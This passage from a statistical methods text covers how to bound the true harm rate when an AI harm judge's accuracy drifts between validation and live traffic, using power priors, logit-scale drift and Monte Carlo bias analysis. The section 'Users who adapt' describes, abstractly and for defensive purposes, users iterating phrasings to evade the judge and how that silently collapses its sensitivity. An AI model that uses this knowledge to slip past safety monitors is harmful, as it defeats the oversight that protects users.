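The team can check its τ by leaving out one group at a time, recalculating the average and τ from the rest, and seeing whether the omitted group's observed rate falls in the predicted range. The range has to allow for drift in the omitted group, sampling error in that rate, and uncertainty in the average of the others.

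Leaving out version B, which has the highest false-positive rate, reduces the estimated τ from 0.21 to 0.05 points. The other four versions predict that B's false-positive rate is between 0.2% and 1.5%, which only just includes its actual rate of 1.5%. They also predict that its sensitivity is between 85% and 100%, but it was 81%.

That range is too narrow because it treats τ as known, when four groups give only a very rough estimate of it. Replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18, the value from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, lowers the bottom of the range to 80%, so it includes B. If groups still fall outside the wider range, either the team's τ is too small or the groups are too dissimilar for a single τ to describe them.

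When the groups are ordered in time, each should be predicted only from earlier ones. Using τ to predict the next version assumes that it is a random draw from the same collection, and a trend breaks that assumption. Suppose the five false-positive rates had arrived in ascending order, from 0.5% to 1.5%. The estimate of τ would still be 0.21 points, but a straight line through the rates would predict 1.7% for the next version, more than three times τ above the average. That would also exceed the live flag rate of 1.5%, so false positives alone could account for every flag.

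### How much judges have drifted between target models

A team can compare its own figure with published measurements to see whether it is implausibly small. Fiedler's biology test used a third of its 717 questions to measure the judges' errors. Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's answers and 0.094 on Gemma's, and the 95% interval for the lower figure included zero. Mistral recognized 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J also fell for a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, from 0.528 to 0.181, so the problem was not limited to Mistral.

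Fiedler published s and specificity, with intervals, for both target models in all four subjects, of which biology was the worst. This is enough to apply the subtraction to real judges. Each combination of subject and model can be treated as a group, giving eight groups per judge. To isolate the effect of the target model, an analyst can instead compare the two models within each subject. The squared difference between two groups averages 2τ² plus the sampling variance of the difference, so the four pairs also give an estimate of τ.

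| What changes between groups | Judge | τ for f | τ for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and target model | Mistral Large | 17 points | 11 points |
| Subject and target model | Gemma 4 31B | 16 points | 18 points |
| Target model only | Mistral Large | 5 points | 9 points |
| Target model only | Gemma 4 31B | 2 points | 8 points |

The values are rough, since they come from eight groups or four pairs. Even so, τ for the false-positive rate is at least three times as large when the subject changes too. A team that estimated τ from successive models on the same traffic would badly understate how far the judge's accuracy could move when users bring new topics.

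These judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 72% of incorrect answers, so a drift of 17 points cannot be applied directly to a harm judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. It can be roughly translated using the log-odds scale, which also keeps rates from drifting below zero. On that scale, Mistral Large's typical drift in f multiplied or divided the odds of a false positive by 2.1 when subject and model both changed, and by 1.3 when only the model did. If the same factors applied at low rates, a 1% false-positive rate would typically stay between 0.5% and 2.1% in the first case and between 0.8% and 1.3% in the second. The narrower range is close to the 0.21 points in the running example. However, the assumption that the same factors apply at low rates should not be relied on, because it cannot be tested with Fiedler's data.

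Fiedler's mathematics results show the risk of setting τ to zero when a test finds no drift. Mistral Large's J was 0.12 lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, but the interval included zero. Although Gemma and Qwen were almost exactly tied, correcting both with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6).

### Drift between versions of coding agents

Li's study is closer to the case of a service that keeps updating its target model. There, the correction raised the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. To find out how much of that rise was noise, Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among agents that had attempted the same task with the same result, which removes any dependence on the agent. In 200 such simulations, the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average. With the real verdicts it multiplied the error by 5.2, more than in any of the simulations,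 so noise cannot explain the whole increase.

The 19.5 points still overstate what would happen with a good judge. J was typically between 0.19 and 0.38 for the three judges in the comparison, so the correction multiplied every change in their behaviour by roughly 2.6 to 5.3, compared with 1.12 for the harm judge in the running example. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through the study. On the cases that all four judges completed, reusing old error rates raised Claude Opus 5.5's error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

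The more useful evidence for τ is how much the false-positive rate varied, where a false positive is a failed fix that the judge accepted. Across 35 agents, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 95.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 2.0% to 69.0% for GPT-6 Sol. Those ranges exaggerate drift, because agents failed on different tasks and the best ones had few failures to judge. But even when agents were compared on the same tasks, the judges' false-positive rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more capable half of the agents than for the less capable half.

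τ does not capture this kind of trend. A new version is usually more capable than its predecessors, so it would fall at or beyond one end of the past range more often than a random draw would. If a harm judge showed the same pattern, the team would do better to fit a line through past versions and estimate τ from the scatter around it.

Li found a different cause of drift in a customer-service benchmark. By the benchmark's scoring, GPT-4o completed 9.0 points fewer retail tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy barred agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the scoring did not penalize it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge's instructions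 had not changed, but they were stricter than the scoring, which affected Claude most. A harm judge could react in the same way to a target model that starts restating dangerous requests before refusing them. If no earlier version had the habit, the jump in f could not be predicted from past groups.

### Drift with the length of the task

The largest reported drop in sensitivity, from 84–88% on short web-agent records to 18–48% on long ones, is the least well documented. The records come from AgentRewardBench, a public set with expert labels, but Ameur and colleagues cite no publication for the earlier analysis that produced the figures. Until someone repeats that analysis, the figures are a reason to test long conversations separately but a poor basis for a numerical τ.

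Li divided the same benchmark's 1,106 records by agent instead of by length and found much smaller differences. On the same tasks, the 15 automatic evaluators accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 5.0 points more often than failures by other agents, and failures by Llama 3.3 an average of 6.7 points less often. Applying one agent's error rates to another raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The experts agreed on only 89% of the 84 records that two of them labelled, so some of the variation may come from the labels.

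The two analyses are compatible. If agents produce a similar mix of short and long records, the judge's average error rate could be similar across agents even if it is far higher on long records. A τ computed between agents would then understate how far accuracy could move if record lengths changed.

### How medical tests vary

Medicine has many more groups to work with. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues, 2013) examined 416 studies of diagnostic tests from 23 meta-analyses, each with 10 to 39 studies. In 8 of the 23, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with how common the disease was. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Usher-Smith and colleagues put the fall in specificity at 0.1 to 0.5 points for each additional point of prevalence.

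The size of this effect does not apply to the running example, where harm makes up 9.1% of the validation set and about 0.56% of live traffic. At the shallowest slope, that 8.5-point difference would reduce the live false-positive rate from 1.0% to 0.15% and raise the estimated harm rate from 0.56% to 1.5%. At the steepest slope, the false-positive rate would be negative. The reasons for the higher prevalence also differ. A hospital clinic sees more disease because doctors refer patients who look ill, including healthy people who resemble the sick. The team in the example made harm more common by adding harmful outputs, which left the harmless ones unchanged.

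The direction of the effect is still a useful warning. If the team drew its harmless validation outputs from conversations that had already raised suspicion, those outputs would resemble the healthy patients in the clinic. The judge would then make fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in validation, and the corrected harm rate would be too low. Medical studies also vary for reasons other than prevalence, so the slopes do not measure all of τ.

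### What these figures can tell a team with a harm judge

The judges in the studies by Fiedler, Li and Ameur and colleagues graded whether answers were correct or tasks were completed. Passes and failures were both common, and many of the judges were barely better than guessing on some groups. Most traffic is usually easier for a harm judge to classify, and the difficult cases are a small share of borderline outputs. Its false-positive rate may therefore drift by far fewer percentage points than theirs did. But the rate also needs to be far more stable, because a rise of half a percentage point is enough to account for all the apparent harm in the running example.

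The direction in which judge accuracy drifts does not transfer reliably even between similar tasks. On AgentRewardBench, the judges accepted 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other had. Li registered a prediction that the coding judges would show the same tendency, but they accepted failed fixes 38 to 48 percentage points less often when all the other agents had solved the task than when none had.

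Afrin and Shihab's results give no support for using a smaller τ when new traffic has a similar overall rate to the old. They tested thirteen judges on eight kinds of task, with 1,176 transfers of a recalibration from one task to another, to see whether the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks predicted how badly the recalibration would fail. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Their judges gave probabilities instead of flags, so the result applies only loosely to s and f.

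Outside studies are therefore most useful for showing which changes to test and for questioning a τ that seems too optimistic. The value of τ should come from the team's own judge and labels.

### Users who adapt

Past variation in accuracy is least informative when people are trying to get around the judge. Ordinary changes in topic or style raise accuracy on some outputs and lower it on others. A user who wants to evade the judge tries phrasings until one works, then repeats it or passes it on. The resulting harmful outputs are selected from the judge's worst cases, so its average accuracy on past groups is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

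Suppose a phrasing that the judge catches only 10% of the time spreads among users, and in one month 5,000 harmful outputs replace harmless ones. The true harm rate rises by 0.5 points, from 0.56% to 1.06%. The judge flags 500 of the new outputs, but about 50 false alarms disappear with the harmless outputs, so flags rise by 450. The corrected harm rate rises by 0.05 points, a tenth of the real increase. Overall sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to about 0.52, a drop of about 38 points, which is more than seven times the τ of 5.1 points. Under a normal distribution with that τ, such a drop would be practically impossible.

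Teams often retrain the judge or rewrite its prompt after each known attack. If they then rescore the old examples with the improved judge, every past group shows high sensitivity and τ comes out too small. The judge's original verdicts, made when each attack was new, are better evidence. A team that kept them can compare sensitivity on each attack's first appearance with sensitivity on the attacks already known at that time. This comparison still covers only the attacks that someone eventually found.

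## Discounting the validation data with a power prior

Once a team has a value for τ, it can widen the interval by counting each validation label as less than one label. In the running example, 5,000 harmless labels might count as only 900 if the judge's false-positive rate could have moved by a few tenths of a percentage point. The team then repeats the standard calculation with 900 in place of 5,000, which leaves the estimated harm rate about the same.

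Medical statisticians discount old data with a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It lets them include an old clinical trial in the analysis of a new one without giving the old patients full weight. Here the validation set corresponds to the old trial and live traffic to the new one.

### How the discount works

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes what an analyst believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the current data. The likelihood is the probability of some observed data at each possible value of that quantity. The power prior for the false-positive rate is

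prior for f ∝ (likelihood of the validation data)^a0 × initial prior for f,

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the discount weight a0 lies between 0 and 1. The initial prior describes the analyst's beliefs before validation, and is usually vague. With a0 = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule applied to the validation data as usual. With a0 = 0 the validation data drop out and only the initial prior remains.

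For counts, the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. The judge flagged 50 of 5,000 harmless validation outputs, so the likelihood is proportional to f⁵⁰(1 − f)⁴⁹⁵⁰. Raising it to the power a0 multiplies both exponents by a0. If the initial prior is a beta distribution, a standard family for proportions, with parameters b and c, the result is another beta distribution:

Beta(b + 50 × a0, c + 4,950 × a0).

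*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* uses the same form to carry adult patients' response rate into a trial in children. At a0 = 0.1, the judge's record counts as 5 false alarms in 500 outputs, so the rate is still 1% but is based on a tenth of the evidence. In *hdbayes*, a paper on software for these methods, Alt, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a0 times the number of old observations the effective sample size.

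Sensitivity and the false-positive rate can have different weights, because harmful validation outputs inform only s and harmless ones inform only f. A team that fears evasion but trusts its estimate of the false-positive rate could discount the harmful outputs heavily and the harmless ones lightly. Nifong, Psioda and Ibrahim (2021), in *The Scale Transformed Power Prior for Use with Historical Data*, describe a related version that borrows old information about some quantities but not others. Alt and colleagues' software accepts a separate weight for each old dataset, so labels from the latest target model could count for more than labels from the oldest.

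The table applies one weight to both s and f in the running example.

| a0 | Harmless labels count as | Harmful labels count as | Standard error of harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.158 points | 0.25% to 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 250 | 0.223 points | 0.12% to 1.00% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 0.498 points | 0% to 1.54% |

Discounting multiplies the number of labels in each validation variance by a0, so the validation part of the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√a0, which is 1.41 at a0 = 0.5 and 3.16 at a0 = 0.1. The flag rate's sampling error, which is much smaller, does not change. At a0 = 0.1 the formula's lower limit is −0.41%, which the table shows as zero.

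### When few effective labels remain

Heavy discounting makes the choice of initial prior important. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* uses a uniform initial prior, Beta(1, 1), which adds one imaginary flagged output and one imaginary unflagged output. With all 5,000 labels at full weight, this raises the average f only from 1.00% to 1.02%. At a0 = 0.1, it raises the average f to 1.20%, because 5 flags in 500 become 6 in 502. With the same adjustment to s, the corrected harm rate drops from 0.56% to 0.35% without any new data about the judge.

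A team can avoid this by using Beta(0, 0), which adds no imaginary outputs, but that prior fails if the judge flagged none of the harmless validation outputs. The estimate of f is then exactly zero with no spread, and discounting can't add any because a discounted count of zero is still zero. The team would need a different initial prior, and the width of the interval would depend entirely on which one it chose.

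The beta distribution also becomes lopsided. At a0 = 0.1, its central 95% runs from 0.33% to 2.04%, while the normal approximation gives 0.13% to 1.87%. With s held at 0.90, using the beta distribution instead of the normal approximation lowers the upper limit for the harm rate from 1.54% to about 1.3%.

About 13% of that distribution lies above the live flag rate of 1.5%, which would imply a negative harm rate. A full Bayesian calculation allows only harm rates between 0 and 1, so it drops those values. The average f then falls to about 0.88% and the average harm rate rises to about 0.70%. A team that reports this average harm rate should explain that the increase comes from the discount, not from a more harmful service.

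### Matching the weight to the drift

The weight can be calculated from τ by requiring the discounted variance to equal the true uncertainty about the live rate. Write v for the sampling variance of the validation estimate, which for the false-positive rate is f(1 − f)/r with r harmless labels. Discounting changes v to v/a0. If live accuracy differs from the validation value by an independent drift with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the total variance is v + τ². Setting the two equal gives

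a0 = v / (v + τ²).

If τ is 0.3 percentage points for f, then τ² is 0.09 squared percentage points. With 5,000 harmless labels, v is 0.0198 in the same units, so a0 = v/(v + τ²) = 0.0198/0.1098 = 0.18, and the 5,000 labels count as about 900. For sensitivity, the same formula with the earlier τ of 5.1 points gives a weight of 0.065, so the 500 harmful labels count as 33. With both weights, the standard error of the harm rate is 0.37 points and the 95% interval runs from zero to 1.29%. Giving the sensitivity labels full weight would move the upper limit by less than 0.01 points.

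The formula also gives the drift implied by a chosen weight. For the false-positive rate, a0 = 0.5 corresponds to a τ of 0.14 points and a0 = 0.1 to 0.42 points. The lower limit of the harm interval reaches zero when the common weight falls to about 0.30, which corresponds to a τ of 0.21 points. The five target-model versions varied by this amount, so ordinary differences between versions are enough to leave the team unsure whether the service produces any harmful outputs.

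Chen and Ibrahim (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* that, for normally distributed data with known variances, a power prior with a suitable a0 gives exactly the same result for the new value as a hierarchical model. Their hierarchical model treats the old and new values as two draws from a common distribution with an unknown mean. For counts and other kinds of data, the match is approximate and needs large samples.

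Their formula has 2τ² where the one above has τ², because their τ measures how far each setting lies from the common mean, and the old and new settings both vary around it. In the formula above, τ is the typical gap between the old and new settings. If versions of the target model vary by 0.21 points around their mean, and all the validation labels come from one version, the typical gap to the next version is √2 × 0.21, or 0.30 points.

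If the labels come from five versions, their average varies less and the gap shrinks to the 0.23 points calculated earlier, which raises a0 from 0.18 to 0.26. *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) extends the equivalence to several old datasets, and its formula for five equal groups also gives 0.26. A team that uses the between-version figure for a validation set from a single version will therefore discount too little.

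### The limit on what old labels are worth

Multiplying a0 by the number of harmless labels gives their effective sample size. Written in reciprocals, the formula becomes

1 / effective sample size = 1/r + τ² / (f(1 − f)).

As r grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. The effective sample size can therefore never exceed f(1 − f)/τ², which is 0.0099/0.000009, or 1,100, in the running example. At that limit, the uncertainty about f comes only from drift, which more labels from the old source cannot reduce.

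The weight has to fall as the validation set grows. Chen and Ibrahim call this desirable, because otherwise a large amount of old data could dominate the result. The last column below gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that would contain the live false-positive rate if the team instead kept the weight that suited 5,000 labels and drift had a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

| Harmless labels | Matched a0 | Effective sample size | Coverage if a0 stays at 0.18 |
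|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 900 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 0.022 | 1,080 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 0.0022 | 1,100 | 17% |

With a fixed weight a0, the interval keeps narrowing as labels accumulate, just as it would without discounting. A rule such as "count old labels at half weight" will therefore make a team overconfident if it keeps labelling from the same source. It is safer to fix τ and recalculate a0 whenever the validation set grows.

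### Why live flags cannot set the weight

A clinical trial records its new patients' outcomes, so statisticians can compare them with the earlier results. With live traffic, we have only the judge's flags, and any false-positive rate below 1.5% is consistent with those flags for some harm rate.

Suppose an analyst considers a0 = 1 and a0 = 0.1 equally likely, and every harm rate equally likely. After a million live outputs with a flag rate of 1.5%, the probability of a0 = 1 would rise from 50% to only about 54%. It would rise because the discounted distribution puts 13% of its probability on false-positive rates above 1.5%, which the observed flag rate rules out, so the increase is not evidence that the judge is stable. Another million outputs would barely change the probability.

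Live flags help to choose a0 only when they imply an impossible harm rate. The flag rate of 0.8% in the earlier example would favour a0 = 0.1 over a0 = 1 by about five to one, but a rise in f cannot be detected this way.

Human labels on live outputs would allow a comparison with the validation data, but one comparison gives little information about how much drift is typical. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) found that data from two drug trials with nearly identical results barely changed a uniform prior for a0. One option they suggest is to set a0 to a fixed value based on outside knowledge.

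A team with no past groups to learn this from has to rely on someone's judgement, which tends to be overconfident. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. If an expert that overconfident gave a τ of 0.3 points, and errors were normally distributed, a realistic τ would be about 0.63 points. The matched weight would fall from 0.18 to 0.05, and the 5,000 labels would count as about 240.

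Alt and colleagues recommend trying several weights to see how much the result depends on them. For the harm rate, intervals at several values of τ are more informative than a single interval at a weight that cannot be checked against the data, because readers can see how much drift it would take to change the conclusion.

### The best fixed discount for prediction

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, approaches the choice of weight from a different direction. Instead of assuming a distribution for drift, he asks which fixed a0 gives the best predictions when the old and current data differ by a known amount. Log-loss scores a forecast by how little probability it gave to what happened. It is measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. For N old observations, the best weight is

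a0 = d / (2ND + d).

Here d is the number of unknown parameters, which is 1 for a single rate such as f. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse, on average, the current rate fits an old observation than the old rate does. If the two rates are equal, D is zero and the old data should get full weight.

The weight above minimizes the sum of two losses. The first, (d/2) × ln(1/a0), comes from discarding information in the old data and grows as the weight shrinks. The second, a0 × (ND + d/2), comes from tying the forecast to the old rate and grows with the weight. At this weight, the old data's effective sample size cannot exceed d/(2D), however large the dataset.

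When drift is small, D is approximately the squared drift divided by 2f(1 − f). Substituting this into Reznik's formula gives v / (v + drift²), the same expression as before with the actual drift in place of its typical size. The exact divergence depends slightly on the direction of the drift. With 5,000 labels, the best weight would be 0.21 if the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.3% and 0.15 if it fell to 0.7%. The approximate formula gives 0.18 in both cases.

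Reznik proves the result for categorical data, including yes-or-no outcomes, up to small error terms, and derives it by large-sample approximation for other smooth statistical models. He also checked it by exact calculation for rates between 20% and 50%, where the best weight was within 2% to 11% of the formula's. In one case, with 1,000 old observations and a rate that had moved from 30% to 50%, the loss was 67.4 nats at full weight and 3.2 nats at the best discount. None of the checks used rates near 1%, where 900 effective labels contain only nine false alarms and large-sample formulas are less reliable.

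The paper also shows why a team should discount all its labels rather than discard some. A random subset of 900 harmless outputs would contain 9 false alarms on average, but could easily contain as few as 4 or as many as 15. Discounting keeps the false-alarm rate estimated from all 5,000 outputs and reduces only the confidence in it. For large old datasets, Reznik puts the advantage of discounting at up to half a nat per parameter.

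The formula takes D as an input, so the team must already know how far accuracy has moved. Reznik suggests estimating D from the spread between several old datasets, which again relies on the comparison of past groups. He argues that a rough value is enough because using twice the best weight loses only 0.15 nats. But by the same calculation, a weight ten times too large loses about 3.3 nats, and underestimating D tenfold has nearly the same effect when the validation set is large.

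A weight that predicts only slightly worse can also give an interval with much worse coverage. If the correct weight for f is 0.18 and the team uses 0.36, its nominal 95% interval contains the live rate only about 83% of the time. Reznik's criterion scores a weight by how well it forecasts individual observations, here the judge's verdicts on outputs known to be harmless. It is not designed to give a harm-rate interval the right coverage, and he notes that other aims would lead to a similar trade-off with a different constant.

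### Drift in a known direction

The main objection to discounting is that it spreads uncertainty around the old value even when the team has reason to think accuracy has moved in one direction. A power prior uses the same f and s for validation and live traffic, so the team can use it to express doubt about the old figures but not a belief that sensitivity has probably fallen.

Discounting can fail badly, as in the earlier example where users learned to evade the judge and its sensitivity fell from 0.90 to about 0.52. For a 95% interval around 0.90 to reach that far under the normal approximation, the team would have to count its 500 harmful labels as about 2.4. With no imaginary outputs added, the corresponding beta distribution would give a probability of roughly 40% that the judge catches more than 99% of harmful outputs. So much discounting gives substantial probability to near-perfect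 performance, when the team's concern was that the judge had become much worse.

Known drift in the false-positive rate causes a similar problem. Suppose a new target model has a trait that can only add false alarms. The true harm rate is then probably below 0.56%, but discounting widens the interval in both directions. If the team can measure the trait's effect, it should correct f first and discount only for the remaining uncertainty. If it knows only the direction of the effect, it needs a method that can shift the centre of the distribution or rule out one side.

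The discount works well when the drift is modest and its direction is unknown. With τ set to 0.3 points, if f rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the discounted interval would contain the true harm rate almost every time, compared with 71% of the time for the standard interval. If f rose to 1.5%, coverage would be about 86%, compared with 6%. If f rose to 2.0%, an increase of more than three times τ, neither interval would be reliable. The calculation changes only the label counts, so a reader who thinks 900 effective labels is too many can replace that number and recompute the interval by hand.

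## Giving the drift its own probability distribution

A power prior lets a team express doubt about the old figures, but not which way they are likely to have changed. A team that expects sensitivity to fall, or expects a new target model to set off more false alarms, can instead keep its validation labels at full weight and add a drift term with its own probability distribution. If the drift is small and its direction is unknown, the interval is about as wide as under a matched discount. The extra work is worthwhile when drift is more likely in one direction than the other.

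### Drift on the logit scale

The model for the false-positive rate is

logit(live f) = logit(validation f) + drift in f,

and the model for sensitivity has the same form with its own drift term. The logit of a rate x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of its odds. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so adding drift can never push a rate below 0 or above 1. A drift of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 1.35, which moves f from 1.0% to 1.35% and s from 0.90 to 0.92.

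Dividing a τ in percentage points by x(1 − x), where x is the rate f or s, approximately converts it to the log-odds scale. This gives 0.003/0.0099 = 0.30 for f and 0.051/0.09 = 0.57 for s. In Fiedler's data, Mistral Large's false-positive odds typically moved by factors of 1.3 and 2.1, which correspond to 0.26 and 0.74 on this scale.

The team then chooses a centre, a spread and a shape for each term. A centre of zero means drift is as likely to go up as down. If a small test suggests that the new target model's style adds false alarms, the team might centre the drift in f at +0.2, which lowers the estimated harm rate from 0.56% to 0.32%. The spread comes from τ. If τ was estimated from only a few groups, a t distribution is safer than a normal one because it gives large drifts more probability.

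The spread of the drift distribution can also grow with time. *Estimating maternal mortality using data from national civil registration vital statistics systems* (Peterson, Chou and colleagues, 2019) models how accurately death records identify maternal deaths. Each country's sensitivity and specificity take a random step every year, so the estimates become less certain the further they are from the last careful study. The United Nations group that publishes maternal mortality figures uses this model. If a judge's logit took independent monthly steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, its total drift would have a standard deviation of 0.3 nine months after validation, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps.

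The two drift terms may be correlated. A judge that becomes stricter about what counts as harmful flags less of everything, so s and f fall together. If both logits fell by 0.3, s would be 0.87 and f 0.74%, and a flag rate of 1.5% would imply a harm rate of 0.88%. If a judge instead gets worse at telling harmful from harmless, s falls and f rises. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) suggests setting separate priors for these two kinds of change, because the net correlation between the drift terms is hard to guess. While harm is rare, the correlation has little effect. In the running example, the margin is 0.73 points with no correlation, 0.78 with a perfect positive correlation and 0.67 with a perfect negative one.

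### Running the simulation

With these choices made, a short program can produce the interval:

1. Draw validation values of f and s from distributions that reflect their sampling error, such as Beta(50, 4,950) for f and Beta(450, 50) for s.
2. Draw a drift for each, add it to the logit, and convert back to a rate.
3. Draw a flag rate from its own sampling distribution, which is very narrow for a million outputs.
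4. Solve for the harm rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction.
5. Repeat many thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

One draw might give a validation f of 1.1% with a drift of +0.2, and a validation s of 0.91 with a drift of −0.4. The live values are then 1.34% and 0.87, and a flag rate of 1.50% gives a harm rate of 0.19%. Another draw might have f at 1.0% and a drift of +0.5. The live f is then 1.64%, which is above the flag rate, so the harm rate is negative, at −0.16%.

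Epidemiologists call this procedure probabilistic or Monte Carlo bias analysis. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, by Lash, Fox and colleagues, offers guidance on the wider family of methods. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* applies the procedure to a study of the weedkiller glyphosate in which 24 people with the disease had reported exposure and 8 had not. Each iteration drew a sensitivity and a specificity from trapezoidal distributions, which are flat in the middle and slope down to fixed limits. It then calculated the probability that each person's reported exposure was right and used those probabilities to reclassify people at random. The method is most useful for large databases, where, as *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* points out, random sampling accounts for only a small part of the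 total uncertainty.

A hand calculation gives a close approximation for the running example. With τ at 0.3 points for f, the standard error is 0.37 points, the same as with the matched discount. The estimate is 0.56% plus or minus 0.73 points, or −0.17% to 1.29%. Working on the logit scale gives a range of −0.46% to 1.09%, which is slightly wider and lower because f has more room to rise from 1% than to fall.

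### Impossible draws

In about 11% of the draws in the logit version, f exceeds the 1.5% flag rate, which implies a negative harm rate. An analyst can keep these draws, set their harm rates to zero, discard them, or avoid the problem with a full Bayesian fit. The table shows the result of each choice when τ for f is 0.3 points and s does not drift.

| Treatment | Median harm rate | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
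| Keep every draw | 0.56% | −0.46% to 1.09% |
| Set negative values to zero | 0.56% | 0% to 1.09% |
| Discard negative values | 0.61% | 0.06% to 1.10% |
| Bayesian fit, with harm rates expected to average 0.2% | 0.21% | 0.01% to 0.78% |

Discarding draws produces a lower limit above zero, which a reader could mistake for proof that the service causes some harm. The limit would be positive however weak the evidence was, because every remaining draw is positive and the interval cuts off the lowest 2.5% of them. Gelman and Carpenter report the shortest interval containing 95% of the probability when the distribution is bunched up against zero, as it is here. Another option is a one-sided statement that 95% of the remaining draws are below 1.04%.

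The share of draws that survive is also worth reporting. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that reads head scans, ran 50,000 draws for an imperfect reference standard, discarded the infeasible ones and treated the share retained as a sign of whether the assumed accuracy fitted the data. In the running example, 89% of draws survive. If the flag rate were 0.8%, only 25% would survive, and the team should suspect that f had fallen since validation.

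Discarding is a crude version of what a Bayesian fit does. Each pair of s and f matches the observed flag rate at only one harm rate. With heavy traffic, the fit gives that pair a weight proportional to

(prior plausibility of that harm rate) / (s − f).

The fit gives impossible pairs zero weight, just as discarding them would. But discarding them weights the remaining pairs equally, whereas the fit gives more weight to pairs whose harm rate is more likely under the prior. The last row of the table assumes an exponential prior with a mean of 0.2%, so higher harm rates are steadily less likely. Its median is two-thirds lower than that of the row above, which has the same judge, flags and drift.

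The two methods nearly agree if every harm rate is equally plausible beforehand and J barely varies between draws. When s varies a lot, dividing by s − f also matters. A pair with s = 0.52 gets about 1.7 times the weight of one with s = 0.90, because a weak judge's flag rate is compatible with a wider range of harm rates.

Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, show that reweighting the simulated draws turns a Monte Carlo bias analysis into a full Bayesian one. In their study of silica dust and lung cancer, the reweighting had a negligible effect. MacLehose and Gustafson (2012), in *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?*, compared these approaches for misclassified exposures in case-control studies. They found that the results can differ substantially, but often under unrealistic priors and in cases that are fairly easy to spot.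 When harm is rare, even a realistic prior on the harm rate can change the estimate, so a team should report the estimate with and without that prior.

A full fit has its own risk, because every part of the model can influence f. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) examines a survey of Melbourne blood donors in which 77 of 4,799 samples tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The estimated infection rate kept falling towards zero as variables such as postcode and age were added to adjust for who had given blood. The researchers traced much of this fall to weak priors in the adjustment, which altered the estimated specificity and so lowered the estimated infection rate. A team that fits a similar model should compare its estimates of f before and after adding the live data. It should explain any large change, because the live data contain no human labels.

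### When sensitivity is more likely to fall

A team worried about evasion can give s a drift that only lowers it. Suppose the drop in logit(s) follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.7. Small drops are the most common, and the median live sensitivity is 0.85. In 5% of draws, s falls below about 0.52, its value in the earlier example where an evasive phrasing spread among users.

With the drift in f as before and impossible draws discarded, the median harm rate rises only from 0.61% to 0.68%. The upper limit rises from 1.10% to about 1.6%, while the lower limit barely changes. The probability that the harm rate exceeds 1% rises from about 7% to 18%. An analysis that reflects the team's worry should show this pattern, which a discount cannot produce.

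The shape of the distribution is still an assumption. By choosing a mean drop of 0.7, the team assumes that sensitivity as low as 0.2 is very unlikely, and it could not tell from live-traffic flags if that assumption were wrong. An exponential distribution also rules out any improvement in the judge. If the judge has been retrained since validation, a more suitable choice would be a mixture that gives a high probability to ordinary drift in either direction and a small probability to a large drop.

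### Learning the spread from several studies

A hierarchical model estimates the spread along with the other unknowns instead of fixing it in advance. It treats the logits from past settings and from live traffic as draws from one normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are unknown. Gelman and Carpenter built such a model during a dispute over a COVID-19 antibody survey that had the same 1.5% positive rate as the running example.

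In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of known cases. Critics replied that false positives could account for much of the result. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed for sampling error in the test's measured accuracy, but not for drift, their interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%.

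The survey team responded by collecting more data on specificity. According to *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), the number of samples known to be negative grew from 371 to 3,324, with 16 false positives. Pooling these samples gives a false-positive rate of 0.48%. With the paper's sensitivity figure of 130 out of 157, the plain formula puts the infection rate between about 0.7% and 1.8%, safely above zero.

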